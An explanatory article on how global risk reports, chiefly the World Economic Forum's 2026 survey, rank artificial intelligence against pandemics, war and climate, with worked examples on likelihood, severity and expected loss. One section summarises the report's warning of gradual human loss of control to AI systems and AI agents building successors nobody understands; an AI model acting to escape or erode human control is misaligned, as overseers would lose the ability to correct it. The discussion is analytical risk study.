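# Global catastrophic risk reports and how experts rank artificial intelligence against other threats

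## What a risk ranking measures

A global risk assessment compares very different threats, such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), by how likely they are or how much harm they would do. Governments, international bodies, insurers and research institutes publish these assessments, and many rank the threats. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has produced 21 annual editions of its assessment. The academic field is about as old. According to *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 book brought "global catastrophic risk" to prominence.

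People rank threats mainly because money and attention are limited. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and then to add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal operational plans. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues carried out the assessment at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that the government assesses national risks on standard scales so that businesses and emergency planners can compare them and decide what to do first.

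Insurers have a commercial interest in catastrophic risks because one event that strikes many policyholders at once can ruin them. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum thanks the broker Marsh and Zurich Insurance Group as longstanding partners on previous editions. The Forum publishes the report to focus leaders' attention on emerging challenges, and says it is not trying to predict the future. But focusing on one threat can draw attention away from another. Willis and colleagues record the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts governments from harms AI already causes, such as privacy violations and political polarisation.

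A rank shows where a threat falls in a list, but not how far it is from the others. The first and second threats may be almost equally severe, or the first may be a hundred times worse. A rank also depends on everything else on the list, so a threat can drop three places while experts think it exactly as bad as before, because their concern about three other threats has grown. The World Economic Forum reports rank and severity separately in its 2026 results. Most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking, and all of them also had lower severity scores, so respondents had become less worried about them in absolute terms as well.

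### How bad counts as catastrophic

Risk lists differ in what qualifies as a risk. The Forum defines a "global risk" as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. It sets no figure for "significant", and its 33 risks range from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to inflation, online harms and labour shortages.

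*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) applied the term "global catastrophic risk" to risks that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. The US Act defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Neither definition includes a number, but *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) reports that the 2008 book also gives a rough threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 meets that threshold, as do several wars and famines. Cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million, would also qualify on numbers alone. Willis and colleagues infer that the threshold must be meant for new and sudden events. They also think deaths and dollars are too narrow a measure, and in their own assessment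 they look at damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

Other authors set the threshold much higher. One threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people at a world population of 8 billion. Another, proposed for climate change, is the death of a quarter of humanity, or 2 billion people. *Global Existential Risks*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, quotes the RAND team, which applied this second threshold and found no published study that predicts a single event caused by climate change killing that many people. Yet respondents to the Forum's survey ranked extreme weather first among 33 risks over ten years. Both results can be right, because a threat can damage a significant share of the world's natural resources without killing a quarter of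 its people.

"Existential risk" is the narrowest category. The US Act defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom's definition is wider and includes any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if everyone survived it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as extinction, and some regard humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. Writers use "catastrophe" for anything from 10 million deaths to the loss of all 8 billion people, an 800-fold range.

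### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Two assessors who agree on which threats to list and on every fact about them can still order them differently if they rank by different measures. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a stated period. Severity is the harm it would do if it happened. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which many analysts call "risk"; Baum gives this product as the general definition of the term. Preparedness is how well people could prevent the event, limit the damage or recover from it.

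Three invented risks over the next ten years show how much the choice matters.

| Invented risk | Chance within ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 million | 0.95 million |
| B | 20% | 20 million | 4 million |
| C | 0.05% | 4 billion | 2 million |

Rankings of the same threats can differ and all be correct, because they use different measures. For threats A, B and C, the order is A, B, C by likelihood; C, B, A by severity; and B, C, A by expected deaths.

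The two lists differ in the gaps between risks as much as in their order. On the severity list, C kills 200 times as many people as B, and B kills 20 times as many as A. On the list of expected deaths, the top risk's figure is only about four times the bottom one's. The ranks are one, two and three on both lists, so they don't show how large the gaps are.

Some real threats are about as likely as Risk C. Willis and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at about 0.0067%, which is roughly 0.07% over ten years.

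A ranking also depends on the period it covers. If the yearly chances behind the table hold steady for a century, the chance of seeing B at least once climbs from 20% to 89%, the chance of C rises to about 0.5%, and A becomes nearly certain. A list of what is likely to happen this century would hardly separate A from B, although their chances over ten years differ by 75 percentage points. The period changes real rankings too. The Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks for severity over two years and fifth over ten.

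Expected loss is often a natural compromise between likelihood and severity for setting a budget, but it is an average, and no actual decade would resemble the average for C. In a given decade, C would almost certainly kill nobody, and otherwise it would kill 4 billion people. A planner who fears losing everything may reasonably give C more weight than a ranking based on its 2 million expected deaths would.

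A ranking also depends on whose deaths the assessor counts. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that, under certain assumptions, perhaps 80 trillion people could still be born. If C, once it happened, had a one in a hundred chance of ending humanity, and the assessor counted all those lost lives, its expected loss would rise from 2 million to about 400 million, a hundred times that of B. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, tend to accept this kind of reasoning. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and other critics point to special duties towards people alive now, above all the most vulnerable. The RAND team tried to write an assessment that both camps could use. Better data would not settle the dispute, so two careful people may never agree on how to rank C.

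Preparedness can also change the ranking. If health agencies had a stockpile that would cut deaths from B by three quarters, B's expected deaths would fall to 1 million and C would rank first. An assessor therefore has to decide whether to score each threat assuming no defences or assuming current ones.

Ranking threats by size is a first step towards a budget, but a finance ministry also needs to know what each measure costs and how well it works. A measure that halved the deaths from A would save 475,000 expected lives, while a programme that cut the chance of C by a tenth would save 200,000. If the two cost the same, a ministry that wanted to save the most expected lives would pick the measure against A, even though A comes last on the list of expected deaths.

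### Four kinds of exercise

The published exercises differ in which of these quantities they try to measure. In a perception survey, such as the Forum's, respondents rate how serious or likely each listed risk seems to them, without giving probabilities. In a scenario-based government register, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat, meaning the most damaging version they still find plausible, and score its likelihood and impact. The British register covers 95 risks this way. In a review of evidence, researchers summarise what the literature on each threat supports, as Willis and colleagues did for six threats, without making probabilities their main result. In a probability forecast, specialists or practised forecasters estimate the probability of a defined outcome by a given date, such as human extinction by 2100.

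Forecasters asked about extinction estimate only its likelihood, because the question already fixes the severity. A severity survey should have respondents assume the event happens and estimate only the harm, but the wording does not always make this clear. The World Economic Forum asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two and ten years, which a respondent could read as either the harm if the event occurs or the expected harm given its likelihood. For risk C, the first reading gives 4 billion deaths and the second gives 2 million.

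Feelings also distort risk rankings. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work Willis and colleagues discuss, found that people's responses grow by smaller and smaller amounts as a harm gets larger, an effect he linked to "psychic numbing". Measured by deaths, C is 4,000 times as bad as A, but few people would feel that it is. This matters less for forecasters, who have to commit to a number, though they can also base that number on a feeling.

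### Why AI is hard to place

AI is hard to assess in all four kinds of exercise, most obviously because it has no track record. Asteroid scientists can date craters and search the sky with telescopes, and they estimate that an object about three kilometres across strikes the Earth roughly once in 10 million years. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. They wrote in 2024 that AI had not yet caused catastrophic effects. They also doubted that structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements, would help much with such a new threat. Forecasters who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe evidently consider even rough estimates useful.

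The absence of past AI disasters is weak evidence of safety because the technology is changing so fast. It also means that assessors cannot check a risk score for AI against a count of past disasters, as they can for influenza, so much of the disagreement about where AI belongs is about which arguments to believe. Jehn and colleagues found that research on global catastrophic and existential risk emphasizes AI more than any other threat, with climate change close behind. That emphasis reflects what researchers worry about and does not measure how likely it is to happen.

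AI could also cause harm in several ways that call for different scores. Criminals or hostile states can use it to automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to carry out. Operators might build AI into critical infrastructure, where harms could accumulate slowly until they cause a collapse. Humans might lose control over their own future to AI systems. If few people died, that outcome would not meet a threshold of 10 million deaths, but it would still fit Bostrom's definition of existential risk. When a survey lists AI as a single item, one respondent may be rating fraud and job losses while another is rating extinction.

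Where AI appears also depends on whether a report covers sudden or slow harm. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses AI as one of 26 chronic risks, which are long-running challenges that erode security or prosperity. The chart of likelihood against impact in the government's risk register is for emergencies, so AI itself isn't plotted on it. AI enters the register indirectly, because the officials responsible for each emergency must show how chronic risks make that emergency worse.

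That arrangement reflects the overlap between AI and the other threats. Willis and colleagues list the amplification of risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among AI's most significant consequences, so how an assessor counts those effects helps decide the ranking. Suppose that risk B is a pandemic, and that a quarter of its 20% chance comes from pathogens designed with AI's help. If an assessor files those cases under pandemics, B keeps its 4 million expected deaths and AI gets none. Filing them under AI instead moves 1 million of those deaths to AI and leaves B with 3 million, while filing them under both counts that million twice. The Forum's respondents face the same difficulty, because "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is one of 33 entries, and misinformation, cyber insecurity and unemployment, all of which AI could worsen, are listed separately.

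## The World Economic Forum's 2026 report

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* bases its rankings on the Global Risks Perception Survey, a questionnaire that respondents completed between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The World Economic Forum published the results on 14 January 2026, and no newer edition had appeared by early October 2026. By then the answers were about a year old, and they predate everything that happened in AI during 2026.

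### How the survey works

Respondents chose from a preset list of 33 risks in five categories: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. Each voted for the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", and the World Economic Forum ranked the risks by number of votes.

Respondents also rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum meant severity to cover effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. It ranked the risks for each period by the simple average of their ratings. Respondents could also nominate a risk they thought was missing from the list.

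A simple average hides disagreement, since two ratings of 4 for AI produce the same score as a 1 and a 7. The Forum also recorded respondents' areas of expertise but invited everyone to rate every risk and weighted them all equally, so an epidemiologist's rating of AI would count as much as a computer scientist's.

The Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. It excluded apparent duplicates and responses that took less than two minutes or gave no answers beyond personal details. The two-minute minimum is low, because rating all 33 risks at both horizons takes 66 judgements, which would leave less than two seconds for each.

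Many people also skipped parts of the questionnaire. All 1,302 voted on the most likely crisis of 2026, but only 1,105 rated severity. That count includes anyone who rated at least one risk at one time horizon, so the average for a particular risk may be based on fewer than 1,105 ratings. Later parts asked which risks trigger others, which policies might reduce them and how the world would look in two and ten years. Only 738 people answered the policy questions.

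### Who answered

The World Economic Forum surveys people from its own network of decision-makers and "thought leaders", whose opinions may differ from those of the public or of specialists in any one threat.

Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe (37%) or North America (19%), while 6% lived in Eastern Asia and just under 6% in Sub-Saharan Africa. About 60% were men, and roughly half were 50 or older.

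The mix of respondents probably has little effect on the top of the two-year list. The World Economic Forum reports that every professional group saw misinformation and "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning governments' use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals, as key risks over two years. Groups differ more on lower-ranked risks. Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards tenth over ten years, while the whole sample ranked them 20th. Only 139 respondents were under 30, so their concern had little effect on the overall average.

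### Where AI came

AI made the top ten in the vote for 2026 and in the ten-year severity ranking, but was far outside it at two years. The World Economic Forum reports these top tens:

| Place | Likeliest crisis of 2026 (share of votes) | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation (18%) | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather events |
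| 2 | State-based armed conflict (14%) | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Extreme weather events (8%) | Societal polarisation | Critical change to Earth systems |
| 4 | Societal polarisation (7%) | Extreme weather events | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | Misinformation and disinformation (7%) | State-based armed conflict | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |
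| 6 | Economic downturn (5%) | Cyber insecurity | Natural resource shortages |
| 7 | Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms (4%) | Inequality | Inequality |
| 8 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies (4%) | Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms | Cyber insecurity |
| 9 | Cyber insecurity (3%) | Pollution | Societal polarisation |
| 10 | Inequality (3%) | Involuntary migration or displacement | Pollution |

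Pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, two of the threats that researchers on global catastrophic risk worry about most, appear in none of these columns. In the full lists, they rank far below extreme weather and misinformation.

| Risk | Vote for 2026 | Two-year severity | Ten-year severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
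| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Infectious diseases | 26th | 27th | 22nd |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd | 28th | 20th |

Respondents ranked "online harms" 12th over two years, 16 places above the entry that includes nuclear weapons. Non-weather natural disasters, which include volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes, came last over ten years, just below shortages of workers. It's hard to believe that respondents think a nuclear attack would do less harm than online abuse. Most were probably allowing for how unlikely the worst events are, even though the Forum asked about severity. Some may instead have pictured a milder case, since the weapons entry also covers accidents at chemical plants. Either way, these ratings do not measure how bad each threat could get.

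AI's average severity score was 3.50 for the two-year outlook and 5.28 for the ten-year outlook. It ranked 25 places higher on the ten-year list, the largest climb of any risk, and the World Economic Forum names this climb among its key findings. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places, from 26th to second, and its score rose by more than AI's. AI climbed one place further only because of how the other risks scored.

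Differences in rank can also exaggerate differences in score. Geoeconomic confrontation came 19th in the ten-year ranking, 14 places below AI, but its score of 4.57 on the seven-point scale was only 0.71 points lower. Adjacent risks between fifth and 19th place were therefore about 0.05 points apart on average, and a slightly different group of respondents might have ranked them in another order.

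### Eighth in one short-term question, 30th in another

AI ranked eighth among the most likely crises of 2026 and 30th for severity over two years, a period that covers nearly all of 2026. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because the Forum counted opinion differently for each.

The ranking counts only each respondent's first choice. Nearly a third of respondents chose either geoeconomic confrontation or armed conflict, and the other 31 risks shared the remaining votes. AI placed eighth with about 50 of the 1,302 votes, or 4%, slightly more than the roughly 3% each risk would have received in an even split.

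A severity score averages the ratings of everyone who rates the risk, including people who would never vote for it. Suppose 4% of raters gave AI a 7 for the next two years and everyone else's ratings averaged 3.35. The overall score would be 3.50, which is what AI received. A small group of very worried people can put a risk into the top ten of a vote while raising its average severity score by only 0.15.

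Respondents were also judging likelihood in one question and severity in the other. Someone could vote for AI because they thought an AI-related crisis was more likely than any other in 2026, then rate its severity at 3 because they expected it to be fairly mild, such as a wave of fraud that banks soon brought under control.

The World Economic Forum instead attributes the low two-year rank to respondents seeing AI's risks either as still relatively distant or as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The Forum inferred this from the ranking, because respondents rated severity numerically but gave no reasons.

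The idea that respondents see AI as a distant risk fits the large rise in its score between two and ten years. It also fits their view of technological risks in general, since 32% expected a "calm" or "stable" technological outlook over two years but only 18% did over ten. It fits less well with the 2026 vote, in which AI was new to the top ten, though the views of 50 worried respondents may not reflect those of the other 1,250.

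The longer time horizon probably explains more of AI's rise to fifth place over ten years than overlap with other risks does. Overlap may explain why AI ranks so far below misinformation over two years, but the same overlap exists over ten years, when misinformation still ranks fourth and cyber insecurity eighth. If respondents were counting AI's short-term harms under other headings, they must have done so less for the longer period, perhaps because they expected new kinds of harm that no other heading covers.

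### What the AI entry covers

The World Economic Forum defines adverse outcomes of AI technologies very broadly, as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition includes generative AI and covers consequences for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies".

This definition would cover a student who never learns to write because a chatbot does the homework, a translation agency that goes bankrupt, a river that data centres drain for cooling water, and a war started by an automated warning system's mistake. It would also cover human extinction, although it mentions neither death nor loss of control.

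Many other entries are more specific than the one for AI. The Forum defines infectious diseases as the spread of pathogens that leads to widespread loss of life and economic disruption, so a mild outbreak does not count. The AI entry has no minimum level of harm of its own. The Forum's general definition of a global risk requires significant harm on a world scale, which should exclude harm to a single student but not necessarily to a billion students. Respondents have to decide for themselves how much harm is enough to count.

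The definitions of AI and other entries also overlap. The unemployment entry includes workers displaced by automation, the misinformation entry includes fabricated content, and the entries for infectious diseases and for weapons could both cover a pathogen designed with AI's help. AI's ten-year score of 5.28 doesn't show which of these harms respondents had in mind.

### How respondents connect the risks

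The Forum also showed each respondent ten risks picked at random from the list and asked them to name, for each one, up to five other risks it would be likely to trigger. It used answers from 934 people to draw an interconnections map, in which dots stand for risks and lines join related ones. A larger dot means respondents linked that risk to others more often, as either a cause or a consequence. A thicker line means respondents more often named one risk as a consequence of the other. The map leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents identified.

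Inequality had the most connections for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn. That doesn't make inequality the most dangerous risk. It could have many connections because it causes other problems, because other problems cause it, or both.

A separate map in the World Economic Forum report shows AI and 13 related risks. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are among the most closely associated with it. The others are:

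- unemployment, inequality and societal polarisation
- online harms, censorship and surveillance, and the erosion of human rights
- crime, disruption to critical infrastructure and disruption to supply chains
- geoeconomic confrontation and the adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing

Armed conflict, infectious diseases and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are missing from this map. The survey method may partly explain why. A respondent who named unemployment, inequality, misinformation, cyber insecurity and polarisation as consequences of AI had no choices left for war. With ten risks per person, only about 280 people would have considered the consequences of AI. Still, the missing links suggest that most of them thought first of AI's effects on jobs, information and computer security.

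The map gives some support to the Forum's view that respondents see AI's harms as part of other risks. But it records how many respondents believe in a link, not how strong the link is. If all of them thought AI would slightly worsen online abuse and a tenth thought it would cause a nuclear war, the map would show only the link to online abuse.

### The chapter on AI

The report's second half covers six themes in depth, and the last, "AI at large", is about the next decade. The World Economic Forum writes in this chapter that AI has changed from a frontier technology into a force that shapes economies, societies and security. Most of the chapter describes how things could go badly, without estimates of how likely that is.

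The Forum cites two very different estimates for jobs. In the first, AI and other changes create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. In the second, AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years, which could push unemployment to 10–20%. In the Forum's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together and produce a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which owners and highly skilled workers prosper while everyone else falls behind.

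Job losses could then cause a recession, because people without work would spend less, and governments with large debts would struggle to pay for support. The Forum expects the political consequences to be greater if managers and professionals lose their jobs, because they have more political influence and expect more security. It imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work.

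A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could replace lost wages, but the Forum doubts that it would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. It cites evidence linking unemployment to depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. It also worries that people will rely on AI for thinking and company, and that convincing fake videos will make it impossible to agree on basic facts.

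The chapter's clearest route to mass death is military. An automated warning system might misclassify a missile test as an attack and trigger a response from the other side's AI system before any human could intervene. The Forum notes that countries are beginning to use AI in managing nuclear stockpiles and in parts of nuclear command and control. Governments that fear falling behind have a reason to deploy such systems before testing them properly. The Forum also warns that AI might eventually help small groups design biological weapons.

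The report calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. It describes a gradual loss, in which people would lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI agents and robots take over more tasks, even if AI never improved explosively. A related danger is that companies will use AI agents to develop better ones until nobody at those companies understands how the resulting systems work.

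By a rough count, just over a tenth of the chapter's about 2,700 words concern catastrophe. That share consists of two paragraphs on loss of control, one on accidental military escalation and a few sentences on small groups with powerful weapons. Including the more general passages on arms races and on armies that work with criminals would raise it to just under a fifth. The chapter never mentions human extinction and gives no estimate of deaths.

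The Forum's recommendations have a similar emphasis. It asks governments and businesses to retrain workers, monitor the labour market, extend social protection and educate the public. It discusses international safety standards only in the final paragraph, where it says they would need cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons. Anyone who cites AI's fifth place as evidence that world leaders fear an AI catastrophe is therefore claiming more than the Forum does.

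### What business leaders fear for their own countries

The Forum also runs the Executive Opinion Survey, whose results for AI look quite different from the two-year severity ranking. Between March and June 2025, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. They picked from a list of 34 risks similar to the one in the perception survey, and the Forum ranked the risks in each economy by how many executives chose them.

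AI came first in three economies and made the top five in 20.

| AI's place | Economies |
|---|---|
| 1st | Germany, Kuwait, Viet Nam |
| 2nd | Ghana, Saudi Arabia |
| 3rd | Indonesia, North Macedonia, Oman, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
| 4th | Georgia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, United States |
| 5th | Belgium, Kenya, Kosovo, Romania, South Korea |

This group has no obvious common feature, since it includes the country with the leading AI companies and several that mostly import the technology. AI ranked highest on average in South-Eastern Asia, where it came fourth. Mainland China was not among the 116 economies, so the survey does not cover executives in one of the main countries developing AI.

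AI did not make the top five in the other 96 economies, often because economic downturn, unemployment and inflation ranked higher. But it made the top five in more economies than some risks that ranked far above it in the perception survey. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked first in that survey's two-year outlook, yet executives put it in the top five in only 16 economies, four fewer than AI.

The difference may come partly from what the surveys asked. Executives chose a short list of threats, much as the perception survey's respondents chose one likely crisis for 2026, and in both counts a risk can rank high even if only a minority chooses it. Executives also judged risks to their own countries. An executive in Kuwait might worry about falling behind foreign competitors, which would not be a global disaster. AI's 30th place for global severity therefore doesn't show that business leaders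 consider it a distant concern.

Individual national results warrant some caution. Just over 11,000 executives in 116 economies responded, an average of about 95 per economy, and a few answers could change the ranking in a small sample.

### The Forum's case for leaving out probability

The Forum comes closest to answering the objection that severity rankings leave out probability when it states the report's purpose. In the preface, managing director Saadia Zahidi writes that the report "does not offer predictions" and presents a range of possible futures so that leaders can prevent or manage them. TRT World's *Geoeconomic confrontation emerges as top global risk for 2026* (2026) quotes her as calling the report "an early warning system" and saying that none of its risks is a foregone conclusion.

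This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the Forum's forecasts are wrong, because a warning can be useful even if the event never happens, and may be what prevents it. The defence works less well for a ranking. By putting extreme weather first and infectious diseases 22nd, the Forum gives leaders a reason to pay more attention to extreme weather, and whether they should depends partly on how likely each risk is.

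The Forum also asks about the future more directly than its disclaimer implies. It says its questions about the world's outlook ask respondents to "predict". The most pessimistic answer, "stormy", means that global catastrophic risks are looming. Among respondents, 8% chose it for the next two years and 19% for the next ten. These answers concern the world as a whole, so they don't show how much of the expected trouble would come from AI.

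The low severity scores for nuclear weapons and asteroids suggest that respondents considered likelihood as well as harm, but nobody can tell how much weight they gave each. A 5 for AI could mean near-certain job losses or a small chance of extinction, which would call for different policies.

Respondents to the vote for 2026 were asked about likelihood, but their answers don't give a probability either. AI's 4% is the share of respondents who considered it the most likely source of a global crisis that year. That share would have been the same whether they all thought the chance of an AI crisis was 50% or 1%.

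## The World Economic Forum's rankings over time

The World Economic Forum used to ask respondents how likely each risk was. It published its first report in 2006 and began ranking risks by both likelihood and impact in 2007, according to *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices*, a study that uses those rankings as data. For *The Global Risks Report 2020*, respondents rated each of 30 risks twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for impact. The Forum plotted the average ratings on a grid and listed the top ten risks by each measure. This let readers distinguish the threats respondents thought probable from those they thought devastating. Weapons of mass destruction ranked second by impact that year but missed the top ten by likelihood.

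### From two ratings to one

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) kept the grid and added a question about when each risk would become a critical threat to the world. The *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped the likelihood rating. Respondents picked nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage each could do within ten years. The top risk on each list got nine points, the second eight, and so on. The Forum explained that people could answer with more confidence if they ranked risks rather than rating them from 1 to 5.

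By 2023 the Forum was publishing separate rankings for two and ten years, and by 2024 it had adopted the present seven-point severity scale.

Weapons of mass destruction fell sharply in the rankings when the survey method changed in 2022. They ranked first by impact from 2017 to 2019, second in 2020 and third in 2021, but never made the top five by likelihood. In 2022, when respondents were asked only about severity, these weapons dropped out of the top ten, and a similar entry in the 2026 list ranked 20th over the ten-year horizon. Respondents probably gave lower severity ratings because nuclear war seemed improbable and they could no longer rate likelihood separately. They are unlikely to have decided within a year that nuclear weapons do much less damage. Respondents in 2026 also seem to have factored likelihood into their severity answers.

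The evidence isn't conclusive, because the survey changed in other ways in 2022. Respondents could choose only nine risks, and the Forum also invited members of the Institute of Risk Management and of its own network for young people. Even so, a severity rank from 2026 and an impact rank from 2019 probably measure different things.

### Changes to the list

A risk's rank can also change because the Forum changes the list. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) counts around 20 risks that were dropped or merged into others between 2013 and 2017. The Forum also split "unmanageable inflation or deflation" into two risks and moved bad urban planning from the environmental category to the geopolitical one. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) finds that from 2014 to 2017 the list had about eight economic risks and, in most years, four technological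 ones, so technological risks had fewer chances to reach a top ten.

Heires (2021), in *World Economic Forum*, counts 12 additions to the 2021 list, which had 35 entries. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) made the largest recent revision. It added seven risks, including censorship and climate tipping points, and reclassified misinformation as a technological risk. It also deleted the entries for failing to limit climate change and failing to adapt to it, because the Forum wanted the list to cover risks themselves and not people's failure to deal with them. "Climate action failure" had ranked first for severity in 2022, and it is missing from the latest ranking because the Forum removed it, not because respondents ranked it lower.

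In 2020, the Forum noted under a chart of past rankings that risks "may not be strictly comparable across years".

### How AI got its own entry

The technological risks in the first edition were nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" and the convergence of technologies. Later editions included AI in a broad entry for adverse technological advances. Heires reports that the 2021 definition grouped AI with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering and quantum computing. About half of that year's respondents expected this group of technologies to become a critical threat in five to ten years, the fourth-highest share for that period.

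In 2022 no technological risk ranked among the ten most severe, and the World Economic Forum suggested that this might be a "blind spot". The same survey asked about international efforts to reduce risks in 15 areas. AI was one of the areas where most respondents thought these efforts had not started or were at an early stage. Respondents evidently saw a gap in AI governance before they ranked any technological risk among the most severe threats.

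The Forum separated AI from "frontier technologies" in the survey it ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published the results in January 2024. That year's vote on the most likely crisis offered 20 options, including AI-generated misinformation but not AI itself.

AI's long-term rank has changed little since then. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) ranked AI sixth among risks over the next ten years, and the 2026 report ranked it fifth. Over the next two years, it ranked outside the top ten in the 2025 report and 30th in the 2026 report. It rose more in the vote on the most likely crisis of the coming year, from 13th in 2025 to eighth in 2026.

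The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) extends this record further back, listing "adverse tech advances" as the eighth most severe risk over ten years in the 2022 edition. But that edition's severity top ten contained no technological risk. The article's other 2022 rankings match the answers to a different question, about when a risk would become critical, so the eighth place probably comes from there. A chart showing AI rising from eighth in 2022 to fifth in 2026 would combine answers to two different questions about two different entries.

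### The pandemic

The Forum published its 2020 report in January of that year, when few people outside China were worried about the new coronavirus. Respondents had ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. The five risks they considered most likely were all environmental. A year later, infectious diseases ranked first by impact and fourth by likelihood.

| Edition | Place of infectious diseases |
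|---|---|
| 2007 | 4th by impact (listed as pandemics) |
| 2008 | 5th by impact (listed as pandemics) |
| 2015 | 2nd by impact |
| 2020 | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood |
| 2021 | 1st by impact, 4th by likelihood |
| 2022 | 6th for severity over ten years |
| 2026 | 22nd for severity over ten years, 27th over two years |

The 2020 impact rank was reasonable, since it placed infectious diseases in the top third of the list. The likelihood rank looks worse, because respondents thought at least ten other risks were more likely, but a single pandemic can't prove them wrong. For example, an estimate of a 20% chance of a pandemic within ten years could have been right even though one came within months.

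The respondents' answers in 2021 are also easy to defend. When the Forum published that edition, COVID-19 had killed more than 2 million people and vaccination had barely begun, so much of the harm was clearly still to come.

The later fall is harder to justify. By January 2026, infectious diseases ranked far lower in the ten-year outlook than they had before COVID-19. The new method and the new list may account for some of this, and governments may have learned something about handling outbreaks. But the end of one pandemic doesn't make another much less likely in the following decade. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* describes a similar pattern, in which infectious disease ranked second in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and then gave way to climate risks.

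### The war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, six weeks after the World Economic Forum published that year's report. Interstate conflict was not among the report's ten most severe risks over the next ten years, or among the ten risks that respondents most often expected to become critical within two years. The only geopolitical risk in the severity top ten was "geoeconomic confrontation", in tenth place.

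Respondents had come closer a year before. In the 2021 edition, 49.5% of them expected interstate conflict to become a critical threat in three to five years, ranking it seventh for that period. It came sooner than they expected.

The text of the 2022 report also pointed to danger on the border between Russia and Ukraine, which readers could not have learned from its top-ten rankings alone. The World Economic Forum cited military exercises near the border as a sign that powerful states were testing the limits of international law. It added that tension between Europe and Russia could keep commodity prices unstable.

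Armed conflict rose gradually in the rankings after the invasion of Ukraine, so if respondents were following the news, they were slow to do so. The Forum admitted in 2025 that respondents had "overlooked" it as a leading two-year risk in the 2023 edition, which appeared nearly a year after the war began. It ranked fifth among two-year risks in the 2024 edition and third in 2025, when 23% of respondents also chose it as the most likely crisis of the year, more than chose any other risk.

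### Studies of the report

*Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (2019) uses media reports of events between 2000 and 2014 to build a network of risks that trigger one another. It compares this network with the one the Forum built from experts' answers about the same risks, to assess how reliable each is. It also maps the events by region, because most of them had only regional effects. The comparison can show whether experts and news reports connect the same risks, but not whether the risks at the top of the Forum's ranking happened more often than those at the bottom. Agreement between the two networks might only mean that news coverage influenced the experts' answers.

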